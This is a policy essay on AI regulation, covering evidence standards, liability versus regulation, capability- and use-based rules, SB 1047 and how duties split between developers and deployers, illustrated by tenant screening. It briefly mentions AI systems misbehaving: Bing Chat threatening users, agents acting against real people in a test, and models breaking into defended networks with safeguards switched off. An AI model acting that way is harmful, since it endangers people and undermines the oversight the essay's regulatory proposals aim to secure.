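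Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it. They set the Congress members' letter beside a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and asked readers to guess which was which. They argued that in both older debates, companies with money at stake emphasised scientific doubt and so delayed regulation until long after it was needed.

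Similar wording proves little, since an honest scientist may also ask for more evidence. Stronger evidence comes from S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign to play down the dangers of smoking. After leaving the company, he called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco comparison has a weakness because by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was disputing it. There was hardly any evidence of an AI catastrophe for anyone to dispute. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also discuss, is a closer match. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

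Casper and colleagues give several reasons why existing evidence on AI is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so researchers easily catch a model making openly hostile remarks about a group but often miss subtler prejudice in how it describes people. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

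The same demand for proof can work against tenants. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who dismissed action on AI discrimination because there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of a problem. People who classify risks by harm therefore also have reason to oppose requiring overwhelming evidence before anyone acts, particularly when the companies hold most of the records.

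The proposed remedy depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

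Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Developers would register their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, assess the risks, commission independent assessments and report serious incidents. Governments would set up research institutes and protect whistleblowers. None of these duties requires first deciding which risk is most serious. When Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the 15 in full, while the UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

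The most interesting measure, which no jurisdiction had adopted, would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without a duty to keep records, a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to write down its worries. Casper and colleagues cite published legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in court. Liability alone can thus reward ignorance, which strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A developer could gain much less by not looking for them if it had to record its tests and knew a court would compare them with its competitors' tests.

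Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by pointing out that paperwork is less burdensome than a ban and that the largest developers have already promised the more expensive measures. This is convincing for registration but less convincing for independent assessments at a small company that has promised nothing, which is one reason some technology investors oppose rules on development. Another objection is that reporting may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information.

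Their proposal has a different gap, because a developer could file every report, disclose a dangerous ability and release the model anyway. Process rules make the developer explain itself, but that isn't accountability in Bovens's sense unless someone can penalise a bad explanation. A government that has collected the evidence eventually has to decide what would justify stopping a release.

### When the prospect of paying is not enough

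Someone who prefers courts to regulators could answer that a developer who expects to pay damages for an attack will take care in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

Liability works best when a company understands its risks better than the government does, because the company can choose the cheapest effective precaution, while a regulator may demand the wrong one. Regulation works better when the government knows more. A developer usually knows its own model best, but dangerous abilities can surprise even the developer, and a government that sees classified reports of attacks may know more about the attackers.

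Liability is also weaker when a company cannot pay for all the harm it does or may never be sued. Victims of a cyberattack may be unable to find out which model the attacker used, and a court might hold only the attacker responsible. The last condition, administrative cost, tends to favour liability, because courts deal only with accidents that happen while regulators have to inspect everyone. For the most advanced models this advantage is small, because there are only a handful of developers to inspect.

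*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines in more detail the case of a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Its assets and insurance limit what it can lose, so harm beyond that limit costs it nothing.

Suppose that a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall from $500 million to $250 million, a net gain of $150 million after the cost of the precaution. But suppose the developer, including its insurance, can pay at most $2 billion. Its expected liability would fall only from $20 million to $10 million, so an owner interested only in money would take the risk rather than spend $100 million to save $10 million.

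The precaution pays if it reduces the developer's expected liability by more than $100 million. That reduction is the smaller of the developer's worth and the $50 billion of harm, multiplied by the half-percentage-point fall in the chance of an accident and by the chance that victims sue and win.

| Developer's worth, including insurance | Expected saving if victims always sue and win | If they do so in half of cases | If they do so in 30% of cases |
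|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| $50 billion or more | $250 million | $125 million | $75 million |

If victims always succeed, the precaution pays only for a developer worth more than $20 billion. If victims sue in only half of these cases, the threshold rises to $40 billion. If fewer than 40% of cases lead to payment, the precaution does not pay for any developer, because even a company that could cover the whole loss expects to save less than $100 million.

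Today's leading developers are well above these limits. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to hold potentially record-breaking initial public offerings. A record offering would raise tens of billions of dollars, usually for a small part of the company, so each firm is probably worth hundreds of billions. There is therefore little reason to think that either would neglect this particular precaution because it couldn't afford it.

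The argument still applies to smaller developers and to larger accidents. For example, a developer worth $300 billion might risk an accident costing $500 billion, which is within Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme. Halving a 1% chance of that accident would be worth $2.5 billion to society but only $1.5 billion to the developer, so the developer would reject any precaution costing between those amounts. The developer might also be unable to pay victims its full market value, because much of that value reflects future sales, which a catastrophe might destroy just as the claims came due.

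With the richest companies, the more serious problem is that they may avoid being sued, since their wealth does not help a victim trace an attack. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and insurers that could see developers' tests might charge careless developers more, but insurance would not help victims trace attacks either.

This argument doesn't depend on classifying risks by capability. A rejected applicant may never learn that a false match lowered her score, and may have lost too little to interest a lawyer. Tenant screening companies can therefore escape suit even though they could afford to compensate each person. By Shavell's reasoning, tenants may need the protection of duties that apply before harm occurs as much as hospitals do.

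Shavell's conclusion was also more moderate than the charge that liability comes too late. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using both regulation and liability is generally best, because regulators know too little and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. The reporting duties that Casper and colleagues propose would help with both problems, since a regulator could use the test records before an attack and a victim's lawyer could use them after it.

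### How speculative is the danger?

Khlaaf and Myers West call claims about dangerous AI capabilities speculative. This can mean that no model has the capability, that nobody is using it to hurt people, or that the harm will never be catastrophic. By December 2026, the evidence for these three claims differed greatly.

AI models can already help researchers find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, had described attacks that did not affect any system in use. The December findings, less than five months later, concerned protections that people rely on every day.

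The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also withheld their methods, which is sensible but means the public has to take much of their account on trust. They had promptly reported the findings to the US government and now planned to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

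The companies reported no injury, so this episode would not appear in a record of injuries. A scheme that waited for injury would not have required either company to run the tests or disclose them. Both did so voluntarily, which counts in their favour, but a duty matters most for developers that would not disclose without one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a similar advance in hacking in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It said the two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

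*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made them faster and more persistent, but also noisy and so fairly easy to detect.

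These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor more than they support capability thresholds. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models would not directly stop an attacker who uses a cheap one, but a hospital that had fixed its known weaknesses would have kept out most of these attackers.

But the agency's reassurance covered only the attacks it had seen by late November. A week later, on the day AISI published its results, the agency said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changed the risk calculation for all organisations. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agency also urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Good practice at a hospital also cannot repair a flaw in the mathematics of encryption. Somebody has to design a replacement,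 and thousands of organisations have to install it, which takes years.

A government that waited for a rise in attacks to show up in the figures would also have lost most of the summer and autumn as warning time. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in late September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The agency later said the rise had begun in September.

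Cheap models may also catch up. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that other groups commonly reproduced a new AI result within one or two years. If that still holds, then by the end of 2028 attackers without much money could have the skill that AISI measured. "Speculative" fairly describes the forecast that they would then cause a catastrophe, but it no longer describes the abilities themselves.

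### Classifying by harm without waiting for it

Critics of capability-based classification can reasonably reply that a legislature can classify risks by harm and still act before anyone suffers. Liver damage is a category of harm, for example, and companies must give regulators evidence about it before a medicine goes on sale. Shevlane and colleagues themselves pointed to food, drugs, airliners and cars as industries whose safety rules depend on assessing the risks of new products.

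The objection that harm-based classification comes too late therefore succeeds only against schemes that wait for injury. Most critics in this debate, including Khlaaf and Myers West, do not propose waiting. The objection applies better to the politicians who opposed SB 1047 because no casualties had been proven, but they were not defending any harm-based classification.

The comparison with medicine works less well for a general-purpose model. A medicine has a stated purpose, a dose and a group of patients, so a regulator knows roughly which harms to ask about. A developer may not know which harms its model makes likely until it has tested what the model can do. "Loss of patient records" could appear on any list of foreseeable harms, but AISI's researchers had to run the attack to learn that Astra could break into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. A harm-based law limited to foreseeable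 harm would still need capability tests, because otherwise it would excuse every developer that had not tested its model.

The duty would also have to begin before sale, since a model can do harm during testing or internal use. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents acted against real people. Medicine law is a precedent here too, since companies generally need permission before they first try a new drug on people.

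A duty tied to a particular use works when the person using the system will obey it. A landlord has reason to comply because he can be found and fined, and he has a business to protect. Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital is already breaking the law and will ignore another rule. To prevent that harm, lawmakers have to place duties on someone else, such as the developer, the company that hosts the model or the hospital.

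## The argument for regulating use and leaving development alone

Some investors and software companies want the law to deal with the attacker and leave the developer alone. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), three staff members at the US venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), urged the White House to "regulate harms, not AI model development". The firm has a financial stake in the matter. It said in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) that its funds hold investments in numerous AI developers, including open-source ones, which let anyone download and modify their models.

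People who want to regulate use disagree about which rules to adopt. a16z mainly wants after-the-fact liability under existing laws, and it objects to compulsory audits and impact assessments. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, is more open to duties that apply before anyone is hurt, as long as they concern risky uses. In *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a presentation to a Colorado task force, BSA praised the state's AI Act for focusing on high-risk uses and for distinguishing developers from deployers. For a tenant, the choice between these approaches could determine whether a screening company has to check its scores in advance or only defend them in court.

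### Aiming at the harm

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares an AI model to a hammer. The law punishes anyone who injures someone with a hammer, but there is no separate regime for how companies make hammers. Lawmakers also left alone the technical protocols behind websites and email, and held people responsible for how they used those protocols. On this view, harm depends on what the user does with a general tool.

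The comparison fits the landlord, who could reject people unfairly with a spreadsheet, better than it fits an attack on a hospital. An email protocol only carries an attacker's message, whereas a model that can break into a well-defended network does the part of the crime that most people could not do themselves. Governments regulate how companies make some dangerous products, such as explosives, as well as punishing people who misuse them.

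In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z also argues that predicting misuse is an indirect way to prevent it. The firm calls rules on development a "bank shot", after the billiards shot that reaches its target off a cushion. It says that a government trying to reduce fraud would do better to prosecute fraudsters than to ask everyone who builds a tool to assess whether a fraudster might use it.

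This argument is persuasive for fraud. Any model that can write a business letter can write a fraudulent one, so a developer would learn little from the assessment. A developer can learn much more from testing a model's hacking ability, for the reasons Shevlane and colleagues gave. Governments can also regulate both development and use, since testing a model does not stop anyone from prosecuting a hacker.

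Perault adds that existing laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and unfair business practices already cover most harmful conduct, with no exception for AI. The SafeRent case gives this some support, because renters won a settlement without a special law on AI. But the settlement came too late to get Mary Louis the apartment.

a16z accepts that laws need enforcing, and wants governments to give enforcement agencies more money, staff and technical training. Several of its other proposals would make it harder for victims to recover their losses, however. It suggests capping some damages and barring claims that come too long after a product's release. It also wants each defendant to pay only its own share of the fault.

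Suppose a court awards a tenant $100,000 and finds the screening company 70% at fault and the developer 30%. If the screening company is bankrupt, "joint and several" liability would let the tenant collect the full sum from the developer. Under the rule a16z prefers, the tenant would get $30,000. a16z argues that a startup should not have to pay in full for harm it only partly caused. That is understandable, but the tenant caused none of the harm. The rule leaves victims worse off when a company cannot pay, which is the problem Shavell describes.

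### The burden on small companies

Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A requirement that costs $2 million a year would take a tenth of a startup's $20 million budget, but only one ten-thousandth of a large developer's $20 billion budget. a16z fears that large developers would therefore welcome rules that keep competitors out.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a Substack writer who supported the bill. Few startups spend that much, but many build on open models from larger companies. They could lose access if liability for other people's misuse made those companies stop publishing the models. The US think tank Brookings (2022) raised a similar concern about the EU's draft rules,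 so investors are not the only ones who have it.

Rules on use can also burden small companies, because far more companies use AI than train advanced models. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who pointed out that would-be contractors for the State of California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. a16z avoids this problem by opposing most paperwork for both users and developers, but BSA's approach does not.

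Mowshowitz also checked share prices for signs that the bill would harm the industry. On 17 September 2024, its chances of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on a prediction market. Technology shares did not move substantially then or after the veto. This counts against predictions of severe damage to the whole industry, but it is little evidence about startups, because the public usually cannot trade their shares.

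### Europe's missing purpose

The software industry made a related argument in 2022, while the EU institutions were considering whether to bring general-purpose AI into the AI Act. In a statement led by BSA (2022), ten associations asked them not to. The associations argued that the change would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow AI adoption. They wanted a "balanced allocation of responsibilities" among the companies involved.

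The draft did fit general-purpose AI poorly. Boine and Rolnick (2023) explain in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* that it relied heavily on a system's intended purpose to decide whether the system was high-risk. A system that can do almost anything has no single intended purpose. The associations took this as a reason to leave such systems out, while Boine and Rolnick saw it as a shortcoming of the draft. Some scholars shared the industry's doubts about consistency. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law journal article, argues that the category of general-purpose models does not belong in a truly risk-based law.

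However, if duties depend on a stated purpose, a company can avoid them by not stating one. In a statement to the German parliament, Muller proposed borrowing "reasonably foreseeable use" from EU product safety law. If a provider could reasonably foresee that others would build its system into a high-risk product, the system would also count as high-risk. This approach still regulates use, but it also holds the company that supplied the technology responsible.

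The European Commission has since adopted a similar idea in its guidance. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, quotes a passage saying that the Commission will treat a system presented as broadly applicable as high-risk unless the company consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses. A vague purpose now counts against a company, although the company may still be able to pass responsibility to its customers by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

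### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the state's attorney general. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

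In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

His point about small models has held up fairly well, since the attackers that Britain's cyber agency described in November 2026 were using cheap open models. His point about settings is less convincing. A large model that answers customers' questions for a shop may also be one that an attacker could use against a hospital, and the shop's harmless use does not make it any less capable of an attack.

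Newsom did not want to leave development alone either. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that safety protocols must be adopted. He had also recently signed a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. His veto therefore supports the idea that context matters, but not a16z's conclusion that lawmakers should avoid rules on development.

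CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that nobody can enforce companies' voluntary promises and that the public seldom benefits from them. Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom's real reason for the veto was that the bill covered too few models. Wiener told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was in the legislature. That makes it seem less likely that Newsom's stated reason was his only one, but it does not affect whether that reason is a good one.

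### What a16z accepts for developers

a16z would not leave developers entirely free of rules. In December 2025, it set out nine priorities in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. One is a national transparency standard under which developers of the more powerful models would publish a short list of "model facts", rather like a nutrition label:

- who built the model
- when they released it and what period its training data covers
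- its intended uses and the kinds of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

A customer might find this useful, but nothing on the list would reveal that a model can break into computers or that the developer skipped a test.

a16z treats dangerous abilities separately, suggesting that a federal office could test whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or evade human control. It also wants AI companies to be able to share information about cybercriminals without breaking competition law. To protect children, it would require providers to offer parental controls and have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. These requirements would apply before any harm occurs, although a16z objects to such duties elsewhere.

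The firm's reasoning about cyberattacks is less consistent. It warns that AI could let people with little technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, then says AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it also helps defenders. But even if AI helps both sides equally, attackers may still benefit more, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a hospital has to find and fix many weaknesses, often with a small staff and old equipment.

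By April 2026, a16z had explained more clearly which forms of model testing and certification it would accept. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune and Perault were open to a system in which companies test their models against a range of benchmarks and customers judge the results. They opposed making release depend on a minimum score, which they regarded as licensing. They also opposed voluntary certification that brings legal protection, because it would disadvantage startups that could not afford the process.

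The fear that large companies would shape the tests to suit themselves is reasonable. But customers cannot do much about a model that is dangerous mainly to other people. A hospital does not choose which model its attacker uses, and the attacker may prefer the one with the worst safety score. If a government test finds a serious danger, someone needs the power to act on it.

US policy has since moved towards what the firm opposes. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber abilities in April. In July, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) called the American system "essentially a licensing regime" for the most advanced models.

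### Where the developer drops out

a16z shares Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that harm depends on context, but not their conclusion that hosts should watch for misuse and developers should bear some of the cost of defence. a16z wants courts to presume that the user is liable for what a model produces in response to the user's prompts. A victim could overcome the presumption in some cases, for example by showing that the developer had intentionally designed the product to do wrong.

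One objection is that users and deployers cannot inspect a model's training or change how it works. a16z concedes that developers are better placed to make a model safer, but argues that a developer trying to bring the risk close to zero would make the model much less useful by blocking whole subjects and making its answers bland.

But a duty of reasonable care does not require a developer to bring the risk close to zero. a16z itself supports a product liability test that requires a victim to show that a safer design existed and that its benefits outweighed its costs. That test already protects developers from unreasonable demands, so the presumption is needed only if courts apply the test badly.

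The presumption could also stop victims from getting the evidence they need to overcome it. a16z says the presumption would let developers win many cases at the motion to dismiss, which usually comes before the parties have to hand over documents. A victim would often need to show that the developer was at fault before seeing the developer's test results. Deployers are better placed than victims, because a screening company can at least compare a model's scores with court records without knowing how the developer trained it.

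Another objection is that ordinary users will get the blame. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, give the example of ChatGPT's notice telling users to check important information. They argue that such warnings pass the work of catching errors to users, while the product's confident tone encourages them to trust it. They accept that courts have rightly punished lawyers who cited false information from AI.

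a16z could answer that it mainly wants to punish people who break the law, not people who trust a chatbot too much. That is a good answer for a fraudster. It does not help when the user is the victim, as with a teenager whom a companion app harms, and a16z accepts that children and mental health may need special liability rules. Nor does it cover harm during a developer's own tests, such as the July 2026 incident for which OpenAI accepted responsibility, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

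Mowshowitz's main objection, which Anderljung and colleagues also raised, is that criminals and hostile governments will ignore limits on use, and that a developer cannot control a model people have already downloaded. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can at least close a user's account. Supporters of regulating use can reply that the law seldom prevents every crime, and that a rule for American developers would not stop an attacker from downloading a foreign model. The availability of foreign models limits what any one country's rules on development can achieve, but that is no help to the hospital if the attacker used an American model that its developer had never tested.

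## The argument for dividing duties between developers and deployers

In April 2023, several of the best-known critics who focus on AI's present harms asked the EU to regulate the development of models as well as their use. They included Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Timnit Gebru, who had objected to the Future of Life Institute's open letter only weeks earlier. Present harms come from what people do with a model, which could have led these critics to side with a16z and support regulating only use. By July, the Future of Life Institute was asking for much the same thing as the critics, out of concern about large-scale dangers.

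### Where AI Now and the Future of Life Institute agreed

*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) argued that some faults enter a model before any deployer uses it. A model may have absorbed stereotypes or memorised phone numbers and medical documents, and every product that contains the model inherits the fault. The developer can inspect the training data, but deployers usually cannot. The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) led the work on the brief, which more than 50 people and organisations signed.

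The signatories said that if the law covered only finished products, developers could profit from a downstream use without taking any responsibility for it. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, Myers West agreed that this might give the companies a kind of plausible deniability.

They objected mainly to a clause in the Council's draft of the AI Act. The clause would have freed a developer from its duties if the developer's instructions excluded all high-risk uses and the developer had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. In the rental example, the developer could write "not for tenant screening" in its manual, sell access without asking about the buyer's plans, and leave the screening company responsible for training data that company had never seen.

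The Future of Life Institute wanted EU legislators to delete the same clause. In *FLI Position Paper*, its policy staff Brakel and Uuk (2023) wrote that the builders of general-purpose systems should carry most of the responsibility because they have the money and knowledge to comply. They mentioned discrimination, but also help with chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and abilities that developers had not predicted.

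Both groups also gave deployers some responsibility. Gebru and colleagues held them accountable for the setting in which they use a model. Brakel and Uuk thought deployers were best placed to arrange human oversight, keep records and run extra accuracy tests for high-risk uses.

Brakel and Uuk disagreed with Gebru and colleagues most about how to check a developer's work. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited outside auditors to certify a model before release, using a range of benchmarks, including some for dangerous capabilities. Gebru and colleagues warned against writing narrow benchmarks into law, because a facial recognition model can be accurate overall but much less accurate for racial minorities. They preferred thorough documentation and wide public consultation on the standards. Their warning is sensible, but they set no pass mark and named no body that could refuse a release.

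Brakel and Uuk also wanted developers to ask customers how they planned to use a model, check regularly that they were keeping to those plans, and withdraw access if necessary. The AI Now brief had no such proposal. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) pointed out that the AI Now brief also didn't treat open-source models separately. The Future of Life Institute's proposed definition, by contrast, expressly included them. Customer checks would do little once people have downloaded an open-source model.

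The campaign group AlgorithmWatch took a similar position to AI Now's. It called talk of AI doom a red herring but still demanded rules for general-purpose models. People can therefore support duties for both developers and deployers, whether they start from present harms or extreme risks.

### What a deployer should have to assess

If developers and deployers both have duties, the deployer's duties need a limit. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers recommend that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI, rather than systemic risks or everything that could go wrong. A deployer would start from a harm and work backwards. A tenant-screening company, for example, would start with a wrongful rejection and trace it through the false match, the score and the landlord's habit of trusting the score. It would not have to assess whether the model could help someone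 attack a hospital.

The researchers used the example of intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent. A company that assembles training data can remove known images, which protects every model trained on that data. A model's developer can test whether the model produces new ones. Websites can take images down when a victim reports them, and payment firms can stop serving the sites that sell them. Charities that work with victims know better than any of these companies which images to remove.

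The proposal divides duties according to four criteria from earlier work on regulation: independence, representativeness, expertise and practical capacity. Companies tend to have the capacity and much of the technical expertise, but they are not independent and do not represent the people affected. The proposal therefore calls for laws that require companies to bring in outsiders, or at least reward them for doing so. This is stronger than asking developers and deployers to assess themselves, but it depends on somebody paying the outsiders.

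The researchers accept that model evaluations are necessary, but they do not make clear who should be responsible for a danger that cannot be found by examining any single use. If ten screening companies build on the same model, for example, a single fault could lead all ten to reject the same applicant, and no company would find this by studying only its own service.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), three safety engineers from the University of York, distinguish two kinds of safety work. "Upstream" safety concerns a model's abilities apart from any particular use, and includes tests of whether it helps people make bombs. "Downstream" safety means assessing a system in the place where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard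 for the same robot may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream testers could pass on a list of the ways a model tends to fail, and downstream engineers could work out what each failure would mean in their setting. For example, a driving system trained on French roads might work in Germany but not in Britain, and engineers would have to compare road signs to find out. In tenant screening, the developer might warn that its model is less reliable with types of document that were rare in its training data. The screening company would then test the model on eviction records from every court the company covers.

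This is still largely a proposal. McDermid and colleagues describe linking the two kinds of analysis as a research problem, and they think the work is too large to do by hand. They also suggest that each sector's regulator handle uses in its own field, while a national AI regulator advises it and watches for failures that cross fields, such as every transport booking system breaking down at once. Such a national regulator could also notice that ten screening companies had the same fault.

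### How far each company can see

Passing information along a supply chain is difficult because companies usually see only part of it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the next ones along. A developer may know that the screening company is a customer but not which landlords use the scores, and a landlord may not know that the service contains the developer's model.

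Each company also holds only part of the knowledge that a risk assessment needs. The developer knows how it trained the model, while deployers know how they use it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company can reliably assess the risks, and they doubt that laws built on risk assessment suit these supply chains. This is a serious problem for proposals to divide duties, because someone would still have to combine the partial assessments into a complete one.

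The horizon is partly a business choice. Suppliers of AI services write standard contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens through the service while keeping the right to change or withdraw it. Small customers have to accept these terms. Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft AI Act because it could make a customer that put a service to a new use responsible for how somebody else had trained it, a duty the customer could never meet and might pretend to meet.

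Later research has found more gaps in what each company can see. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user's request arrives. Several companies in a chain can each add their own, and each sees only what it wrote. If the developer tells a model to be cautious about crime and the screening company tells it to flag anything doubtful, neither may realise that the combined instructions make it treat a dismissed charge as a warning sign.

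AI agents complicate this further because they choose their own steps towards a goal and can bring in other AI systems. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a company that uses an agent may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, the supplier may not know either, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the firm that uses the AI, but also regulate its suppliers. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, helped to fund the work, but the proposal to regulate suppliers hardly serves its interests.

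### Who can know, prevent and pay

These proposals suggest allocating a duty by asking who can know of the danger, who can prevent it, and who can pay for any harm. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Brakel and Uuk appeal to developers' knowledge and money, and Gebru and colleagues object to burdening companies that lack the resources, access and ability to deal with a risk. Shavell's work on companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause explains why the ability to pay matters.

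What a company can know has to include what it could find out at reasonable cost. Otherwise, a developer could escape a duty by not testing. What a company can prevent has to include what it could have prevented if it had not given away control. The management company that rejected Mary Louis told her it could not override SafeRent's result, but a landlord who signs away the power to correct a mistake should not be able to use that as a defence.

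Ability to pay should mainly determine who guarantees compensation. If wealth alone determined responsibility, the developer would pay for the harm caused by every careless landlord, and landlords would have less reason to be careful.

Where one company can both know of a danger and prevent it, the duty belongs there. Where one knows and another can act, the first should have to tell the second. If the company with the duty could not pay for a failure, the law could require it to insure or make another company in the chain liable as well. The tenant-screening service would then divide up as follows:

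| Task | Who can know | Who can prevent harm | Who can pay | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer for the model's data; screening company for tenant records it adds | Each for its own data | Developer; screening company if insured | Developer checks and describes its data; screening company checks its records for false matches |
| Model testing | Developer for general faults; screening company for wrong scores | Developer can fix or withhold the model; screening company can withhold the service | Developer; screening company if insured | Developer tests the model and passes on known faults; screening company tests scores on rental applications |
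| Choice of cut-off score | Screening company, from results across many landlords | Landlord, or screening company if it fixes the cut-off | Screening company if insured; large landlords | Screening company discloses error rates; whoever sets the cut-off justifies it |
| Appeals | Applicant first, then landlord and screening company | Landlord can reconsider; screening company can correct the record | Landlord or screening company, for one applicant's loss | Landlord hears the appeal before letting the home to someone else; screening company corrects errors quickly |
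| Monitoring | Screening company for patterns in scores; developer for changes to the model | Screening company can suspend scoring; developer can reverse a change | Screening company if insured; developer for faults it introduces | Screening company checks scores regularly; developer warns customers before changing the model |
| Incident reports | Landlord or screening company for the error; developer for whether other customers share it | Developer can warn other customers | Developer, if the fault is widespread | Landlord tells the screening company, which tells the regulator and developer; developer warns other customers |

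The cut-off score shows why those with knowledge and control also need a duty. Suppose 1,000 people apply for homes, of whom 900 would pay their rent reliably and 100 would not. With a cut-off of 600, the service turns away 60 unreliable applicants and 45 reliable ones. With a cut-off of 650, it turns away 75 unreliable applicants and 135 reliable ones. Raising the cut-off would therefore spare landlords 15 bad tenancies but deny a home to 90 more people who would have paid. Landlords gain from the higher score and bear almost none of the harm, so they have little reason to choose the lower one unless somebody can make them justify their choice.

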